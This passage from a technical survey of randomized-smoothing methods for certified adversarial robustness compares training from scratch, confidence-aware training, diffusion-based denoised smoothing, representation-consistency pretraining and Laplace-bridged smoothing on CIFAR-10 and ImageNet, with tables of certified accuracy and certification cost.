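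They then tried to raise the ACR by favouring easy images openly. Their method starts with Gaussian augmentation and makes three changes after 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs:

- It discards every training image whose share of correct votes is below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ.
- It samples images with larger estimated radii more often, up to about 1.6 times as often as the rest.
- It turns each draw of noise, without changing its length, until the network misclassifies the copy or a few attempts have failed.

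The method kept 91%, 80% and 58% of the CIFAR-10 training images at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. Its ACRs were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the strongest earlier method. Only the lead at σ = 1.00 is clear, because the method's average ACRs over three training runs were 0.561 and 0.759 at the two lower noise levels. On ImageNet, it came close to the best earlier results but did not beat them.

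The effects of the individual changes are more informative than the record. The table gives accuracies in percent at σ = 0.50.

| Training | ACR | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation, m = 4 | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Discarding hard images | 0.627 | 68.4 | 49.5 | 29.0 | 13.0 |
| Discarding and resampling | 0.672 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 32.4 | 16.7 |
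| All three changes | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |
| Consistency penalty, m = 2 | 0.716 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 |

Discarding a fifth of the training images and resampling the rest raised the ACR by 0.110 with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The network probably could not have learned most of the discarded images under this much noise anyway. The sharp loss of clean accuracy came with the adversarial noise. A higher ACR therefore does not require worse performance on hard test images, which weakens the paper's case. At σ = 1.00, though, discarding alone lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

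Sun and colleagues suggest replacing ACR with two measures, the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels and the distribution of vote shares over the test images, measured with a large number of copies. This distribution can be used to calculate certified accuracy for any smaller number of copies without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.00 with only 100 copies and α = 0.01 requires about 81% of the votes, so certified accuracy is roughly the share of images above that level. One network is better than another only if it has more images above every vote share from one half upwards. By this standard, neither Gaussian augmentation nor the consistency penalty is better overall on CIFAR-10, because Gaussian augmentation does better at low vote shares and the consistency penalty does better at high ones.

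The developers of the criticised methods do not seem to have published a reply, but Jeong and colleagues had already defended the underlying trade-off, arguing that a network should leave some images misclassified under some draws of noise because it could classify them correctly only by memorising the noise. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii. They are concerned about uses such as face recognition, where a system could have a high ACR and still fail to learn certain faces. Choosing λ by the whole certified-accuracy curve avoids most of the problem, as long as clean accuracy is also considered.

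### Confidence-aware training

A single penalty weight λ is a compromise because it applies equally to every image. If the classifier already labels 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly, a strong penalty can increase the certified radius considerably by correcting the rest. But if only half of the copies are labelled correctly, the same penalty can push them towards agreement on the wrong class.

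Jeong and colleagues designed confidence-aware training (CAT-RS) to treat such images differently. Confidence here means the share of an image's noisy copies that the network classifies correctly. Each training step treats an image as follows.

1. Draw M noisy copies, normally four, and compute the share p̂ that the network classifies correctly.
2. Draw a random number K from the binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂. If K is 0, use 1.
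3. Add up the K smallest cross-entropy losses among the copies, and divide by M.
4. If K = M, also add a penalty for the worst noise near any of the copies.

The full loss is

(1/M) Σ [K smallest values of −log F_y(x + εᵢ)] + λ · 1{K = M} · max KL(F(x + ε*), ŷ)

A four-step gradient search approximates the maximum over every ε* within a distance of 1.0 of any of the M noise draws. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, a noise draw has a length of about 27.7, so the search changes each draw only slightly. The target ŷ comes from a second network, trained beforehand with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25. ŷ is that network's vote shares over 10,000 noisy copies of the image, so an ambiguous image gets a less certain target.

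Suppose the four copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 2.5, and the network classifies the first three correctly, so p̂ is 0.75. K is 3 with a probability of 42%, in which case the step ignores the worst copy and uses a loss of (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.9)/4, or 0.325. K is 4 with a probability of 32%, in which case all the copies count and the penalty applies. Otherwise the step trains on only the easiest one or two copies.

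The random draw makes the penalty's average strength depend on the image. By the binomial formula, the penalty applies in about 17% of steps for an image with half of its votes right, 75% for one with 90% and 97% for one with 99%. The minimum of one copy ensures that the network has a loss to learn from early in training, when it classifies almost nothing correctly and would otherwise have none. On ImageNet, with its thousand classes, this minimum was not enough, so Jeong and colleagues replaced p̂ with the second network's vote share for the true label.

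At σ = 1.00, CAT-RS had a higher ACR than the consistency penalty on all three datasets: 1.831 against 1.738 on MNIST, 1.607 against 1.491 on Fashion-MNIST, and 1.071 against 0.982 on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 44%, the same as with Gaussian augmentation and 3 points higher than with the consistency penalty.

CAT-RS did not protect clean accuracy everywhere. On CIFAR-10, it reached 62.3% at σ = 0.50 and 43.2% at σ = 1.00, 2 to 3 points below the consistency penalty. Gradient measurements by Sun and colleagues suggest a reason. Under CAT-RS, easy images had gradients 4.28 times as large as hard ones, by far the highest ratio of the methods they compared. Dropping the hardest copies reduces the pressure on difficult images, but the network also learns less from them.

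CAT-RS also needs tuning. On CIFAR-10, Jeong and colleagues set its λ to 0.5, 1 and 2 at the three noise levels, and they found that raising λ still trades clean accuracy for larger radii. But on MNIST at σ = 1.00, they compared clean accuracy with certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 over a range of weights, and CAT-RS gave better combinations than the consistency penalty.

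## Pretrained networks and denoisers as alternatives to training from scratch

Training from scratch on noisy images requires a new network for each noise level and makes no use of accurate classifiers already trained on clean images. One can instead fine-tune a pretrained network on noisy images, or leave the classifier unchanged and remove the noise with a second network, a denoiser. Without extra training data, these approaches have reached higher certified accuracy than training from scratch, both on CIFAR-10 at small radii and on ImageNet at radii up to about 2.0. A 2026 method without noise training has still higher reported figures, but its bound does not prove them.

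### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

A denoiser estimates the clean image from a noisy one. In denoised smoothing, Salman and colleagues place a denoiser D in front of a fixed classifier f and smooth the two together, so the base classifier becomes f(D(x + ε)). The radius formula holds for any base classifier, so denoised smoothing needs no new proof.

Denoising and consistency training both aim to make the classifier vote consistently across noisy copies of an image. A denoiser makes the copies look alike before they reach the classifier, whereas consistency training teaches the classifier to treat them alike. Neither method can recover details that the noise has destroyed. The denoiser and classifier together form one network that runs on noisy images, so a large enough classifier trained on noisy images could in principle learn the same function. Denoising has the practical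 advantage that the denoiser can learn from unlabelled images, while the classifier keeps everything it learned from clean ones.

Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two losses:

- Squared error: ‖D(x + ε) − x‖²
- Stability: the cross-entropy between the prediction F(D(x + ε)) and the class f(x) that the classifier gives the clean image

The stability loss resembles stability training, but it trains only the denoiser and keeps the classifier fixed. The target therefore cannot drift, which removes one cause of collapse. Denoisers trained or fine-tuned with this loss gave better certificates than those trained on squared error alone, although their output images contained strange artefacts. A denoiser for smoothing has to preserve the features the classifier relies on, and these may differ from the features that make an image look natural to people.

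The best denoisers came close to the certified accuracy of noise-trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the denoisers reached 56% at a radius of 0.25 and 41% at 0.5, compared with 59% and 45% for the noise-trained ResNet-110. On ImageNet they reached 33% at 0.5 and 14% at 1.0, compared with 52% and 39% for the noise-trained ResNet-50. Each noise level needed its own denoiser.

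Denoised smoothing also works for classifiers whose weights are secret. Salman and colleagues trained denoisers on other, publicly available classifiers and transferred them to the target. This lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 by only two percentage points, from 33% to 31%. They also certified predictions of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, on 100 images each. To save money, they sent only 100 noisy copies of each image, which would cap the certified radius at about 0.38 for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

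### Diffusion models as denoisers

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise from random input, and they learn this by denoising training images at many noise levels. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used publicly available diffusion models for denoised smoothing without training anything. A diffusion model expects inputs of the form √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise, where the timestep t sets the amount of noise. The procedure for each noisy copy is:

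1. Find the timestep t at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ².
2. Add noise with standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary classifier and count its vote.

These diffusion models take pixels from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, which doubles all distances. A noise level of 0.5 on the usual scale is therefore 1.0 on theirs, so α_t is 0.5 and the model receives the noisy image multiplied by √α_t ≈ 0.71. A radius computed on the model's scale must be halved before it is compared with results on the usual scale.

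Image generation normally takes hundreds of denoising steps. Carlini and colleagues use only one because each additional step adds fresh noise and details that were not in the original image. A single step leaves the image blurry, but the classifier recognises it more often. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, improved results further, raising a Wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0. However, it runs the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy of an image, which is usually too much computation when each certificate requires 100,000 copies.

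Diffusion models owe part of their success to training on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10 and measured a fixed classifier's accuracy on images denoised at σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at 0.5, 68.1% with one trained at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. Denoisers therefore work better when trained on a range of noise levels than on the test level alone. The range has to include the test level, though, as accuracy fell to 16.2% with a denoiser trained only at 0.25.

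On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset. Vision transformers split an image into patches and relate them to one another instead of using convolutions. Certified accuracy was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the best earlier result, and 54.3% at 1.0. At a radius of 3.0 it was only 13.1%, compared with 20% for SmoothAdv. They attribute the decline to hallucination. When noise hides most of the image, the denoiser may produce a convincing picture of a different class, and the classifier then votes for that class.

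The same approach extends to foundation models, large networks trained for general use. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) puts a text-to-image diffusion model in front of CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. The paper adapts this pipeline with a few synthetic images instead of real training data, and reports better provable robustness than earlier approaches that use the full training set. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on a diffusion model's internal features, but it measures robustness by attacking the classifiers, so its results are not certificates.

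### Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images

Denoised images differ from the clean images used to train an ordinary classifier because they contain blur and artefacts. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) studies this mismatch and also notes that errors accumulate over repeated denoising steps. Carlini and colleagues reduced the mismatch by adding noise to images, denoising them, and fine-tuning the classifier on the results with the original labels. This method is Gaussian augmentation with a fixed denoiser applied before the classifier.

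They tested it on CIFAR-10 with two classifiers, a Wide ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT). The Wide ResNet and the diffusion model were trained only on CIFAR-10, while the ViT was also trained on a much larger dataset. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, using the best noise level at each radius.

| Classifier after the denoiser | Extra data | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
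|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | no | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide ResNet, fine-tuned | no | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT | yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Fine-tuning raised the Wide ResNet's certified accuracy by 6 points at a radius of 0.25 and by 10 points at 1.0. As with the consistency penalty, the gain was largest at large radii, but clean accuracy also rose, from 83.8% to 85.9% at σ = 0.25. The ViT gained only about 3 points, probably because it was already more accurate on denoised images. After fine-tuning, the ViT's extra data helped only at the two smaller radii.

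Hallucinated images are a problem for this kind of fine-tuning. If the denoiser has turned a cat into a dog, training on the label "cat" teaches the classifier to call a dog a cat. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, propose a method called FT-CADIS that tries to leave such images out. It adapts the confidence-aware training of Jeong and colleagues to denoised images:

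1. Draw M noisy copies of an image and denoise them.
2. Keep only the copies that the classifier currently assigns to the true label. If there are none, keep the copy with the highest score for that label.
3. Add up the cross-entropy losses of the copies kept, and divide by M.
4. If all M copies were correct, search near each denoised copy for a change that moves the prediction furthest from the mean prediction over the copies, and penalise that disagreement.

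The last step combines denoising with consistency regularization, since its target is the mean prediction that Jeong and Shin use. A weakness of step 2 is that a misclassified copy may be a hard image rather than a hallucination. Updating the selection at every training step lets the classifier recover some of these copies as it improves.

FT-CADIS reached 39.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0, compared with 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues' method. It updated only about 1% of the classifier's parameters, by adding small trainable matrices to frozen weights. The improvement appears where hallucination is most common, but selection and the adversarial search both contribute to it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the consistency target.

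### Agreement between representations

Noise fine-tuning uses the same training step as training from scratch but starts from pretrained weights, so the choice of pretraining matters. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found it hard to train a vision transformer from scratch with Jeong and Shin's consistency loss. They suspected that the network could not learn useful features and agreement across noise at the same time. Their method, rRCM, teaches agreement first, without labels.

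It applies the idea of agreement to representations, the vectors of features that a network computes before its final classification layer. For each image x, pretraining uses a single draw of noise ε at two neighbouring strengths, giving the pair x + t₁ε and x + t₂ε. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the network's representations of the noisier and the less noisy version of image i. For a batch of B images, the loss for image i is

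−log [ exp(s(uᵢ, vᵢ)/0.2) / Σⱼ exp(s(uᵢ, vⱼ)/0.2) ]

where s is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and the sum runs over all images in the batch. The loss is low if the two versions of one image have more similar representations than versions of different images. A network that gave every input the same representation would have a loss of ln B, or 8.3 for a batch of 4,096, so the loss itself discourages the collapse that a pure agreement penalty would allow. A similar loss on pairs of altered clean images helps the network learn features that distinguish one image from another.

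Each pair covers only a small step in noise strength, but together the steps link very noisy images to clean ones. In a CIFAR-10 ablation, Lei and colleagues instead matched noisy images directly to the clean image, and certified accuracy was lower. This fits Jeong and Shin's argument that the clean image is a poor target, although the evidence is a set of curves at one fine-tuning noise level.

The two versions in a pair share the same draw of noise, whereas certification uses independent draws. Fine-tuning corrects this mismatch by training on labels and on agreement between two independent noisy copies. Lei and colleagues set the entropy weight to 0.5 and the agreement weight to 10 at σ = 0.25 and 20 at the higher noise levels. Their formula compares the copies' predictions directly by cross-entropy instead of comparing each with the mean.

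Before fine-tuning, Lei and colleagues tested how much agreement pretraining provides by itself. They froze the network, trained a single linear layer only on clean ImageNet images, and then measured accuracy on clean and noisy ones. It was 72.7% without noise, 55.6% at σ = 0.5 and 44.9% at σ = 1.0.

The vision transformer alone does not explain the final results. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports ImageNet results for a transformer of about the same size with ordinary noise training. At σ = 0.5, it had a clean accuracy of 56.5% and a certified accuracy of 34.6% at a radius of 1.0, no better than a noise-trained ResNet-50. The smaller rRCM network reached 67.2% and 45.6% at the same noise level. The training settings differed, so the 11-point difference is only a rough measure of what the pretraining and the consistency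 loss add.

The drawback is very long training. On ImageNet, pretraining takes 600,000 steps with 4,096 images each, or about 1,900 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the consistency-trained ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it takes about 12,000 passes, compared with 150. Pretraining happens only once, but the network must then be fine-tuned separately for each noise level, for 150 passes on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR-10.

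Lei and colleagues also certified each network at noise levels other than the one used for fine-tuning, which adds to the limited evidence on mismatched noise. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at a radius of 1.0 with certification noise of 0.5.

| Fine-tuning noise | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 90 million parameters | ImageNet, 177 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |
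| 0.5 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| 1.0 | 39.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

Too little training noise was worse than too much in all three cases, which supports Cohen and colleagues' remark about their plot. Training with the same noise level used for certification worked best on ImageNet, but twice that level worked better on CIFAR-10. Each result comes from 500 images, so differences of two or three points are uncertain.

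### Accuracy and cost compared

The next table compares CIFAR-10 results without extra training data, again as certified accuracy in percent at the best noise level for each radius. The first row gives the results Carlini and colleagues list for Jeong and Shin's method, which are slightly higher than the earlier λ = 20 results at the three smaller radii. The second row gives the highest figure at each radius among the noise-trained networks and ensembles in the same list, and no single method achieved all four.

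| Method | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency penalty, from scratch | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 |
| Best from scratch, by 2022 | 71.0 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 |
| Purpose-trained denoiser | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned Wide ResNet | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| rRCM | 73.4 | 61.4 | 48.0 | 39.2 |

The fine-tuned Wide ResNet has the highest certified accuracy at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, but ensembles trained from scratch have higher certified accuracy than it does at 0.75 and 1.0. At every radius on CIFAR-10, rRCM beats the versions of diffusion-based methods that Lei and colleagues ran. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned Wide ResNet beats rRCM at three of the four radii, so Lei and colleagues' statement that rRCM beats diffusion-based methods at every radius does not hold for that model.

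Among methods that use extra data, the ranking also depends on the radius. The fine-tuned ViT leads SmoothAdv at a radius of 0.25 (79.3% against 74.9%), but SmoothAdv leads at 1.0 (39.6% against 35.5%). The two methods used different extra data, so this comparison is less reliable.

The ImageNet figures are below. The figures for the consistency penalty again come from Carlini and colleagues' list and differ by up to 3 points from those given earlier.

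| Method | Extra data | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency penalty, from scratch | no | 50.0 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 24.0 |
| Best from scratch, by 2022 | no | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 |
| Purpose-trained denoiser | no | 33 | 14 | 6 | – |
| rRCM, 177 million parameters | no | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Diffusion denoiser with BEiT | yes | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |

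Without extra data, rRCM has the highest figure at every radius shown, although its lead at 1.5 is negligible. Its networks are also several times larger than the ResNet-50 used for most of the older results.

The diffusion denoiser's performance at small radii depends heavily on the classifier it is paired with. Lei and colleagues repeated the experiment with a classifier as large as their 90-million-parameter network. Its ordinary accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 88.6% for BEiT. Certified accuracy fell to 61.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 41.4% at 1.0. When both methods used 10,000 noisy copies, the smaller rRCM network beat this version by 2 points at a radius of 0.5 and by 6 at 2.0.

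Lei and colleagues also measured how long each method takes to certify one image on an NVIDIA A800 card. Batch sizes and software differed, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Training needed | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | one network per noise level | 4 s | 80 s |
| Diffusion denoiser | none, or brief fine-tuning | 52 s | 232 s (10,000 copies) |
| rRCM | long pretraining, then fine-tuning per noise level | 16 s | 53 s or 101 s |

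The ImageNet times for the other two methods are for 100,000 copies. With that many, the diffusion denoiser would need almost 40 minutes per image. DensePure, which denoises in several steps and takes a vote over repeated attempts, is even slower, needing 52 minutes for 10,000 copies. It gained 3.6 points over single-step denoising at a radius of 0.5 but lost 3 points at 1.0.

Denoising followed by brief fine-tuning is the most practical choice for radii of 0.5 or less if a suitable diffusion model is available. It avoids most of the training computation, and one denoiser works at every noise level. A single noise-trained network is better for classifying many images quickly, because denoising adds a step for every noisy copy at prediction time. rRCM combines high accuracy with fast certification, but it is worthwhile only if a pretrained model is already available or many tasks will share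 one. For small images and a limited budget, training from scratch with the consistency penalty remains competitive at radii near 1.0.

### Certification without noise training

Lin and colleagues propose Laplace-bridged smoothing (LBS) to avoid both noise training and the thousands of network runs in each certificate. LBS never runs the network on noisy copies. It estimates how they would be classified from the clean image alone:

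1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how its last hidden features change with small changes to the pixels.
2. Treat the features as a linear function of the noise, and allow for uncertainty in the last layer's weights. This gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the network's raw class scores.
3. Convert the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities.
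4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound and a radius in the usual way.

The conversion in step 3, known as the Laplace bridge, gives each of the K classes a parameter

a_k = (1/Σ_kk) · (1 − 2/K + (e^(μ_k)/K²) · Σ_l e^(−μ_l))

where μ_k and Σ_kk are the mean and variance of the score for class k. Sampling from this distribution is cheap because it does not involve the network. LBS takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, it cuts the time for one network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

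Lin and colleagues compare three cases at σ = 0.5, with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. Accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset | Training | Source of the votes | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | without noise | real noisy copies | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | with noise | real noisy copies | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | without noise | LBS | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 |
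| ImageNet | without noise | real noisy copies | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | with noise | real noisy copies | 56.5 | 45.4 | 34.6 |
| ImageNet | without noise | LBS | 67.0 | 58.2 | 46.5 |

The rows with real noisy copies confirm that ordinary smoothing needs noise training, for both a vision transformer and a ResNet. The LBS rows, which appear to show that noise training is unnecessary, contradict the vote counts for networks trained in the same way. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires the correct class to win at least 97.7% of the noisy copies. LBS certifies 75.2% of the CIFAR-10 images at this radius, whereas counting real votes certified none.

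The contradiction arises because the bound in step 4 covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The linear approximation is especially doubtful because it holds only near the clean image, and noisy copies at σ = 0.5 lie far from it.

Lin and colleagues write that LBS preserves formal guarantees and support this with a theorem on the approximation error. However, the theorem compares the Dirichlet distribution with the Gaussian approximation from step 2, not with the real network. It also assumes that the scores vary little and leaves the size of the error as an unspecified constant, which the algorithm never subtracts from the bound.

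The half-space argument does not make the LBS radius a guarantee for the ordinary, unsmoothed network. The argument requires a vote over Gaussian noise with the same base classifier at x and at x + δ, but LBS takes its predicted class from a single clean run and builds a new approximation at every input. The reported figures would also be implausible for an ordinary network. LBS reports 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, while Carlini and colleagues note that modern classifiers often have almost no accuracy left under attacks of that length. LBS therefore provides a fast estimate, not a certificate of the kind that Cohen and colleagues proved, and its figures should not be ranked with certified accuracies.
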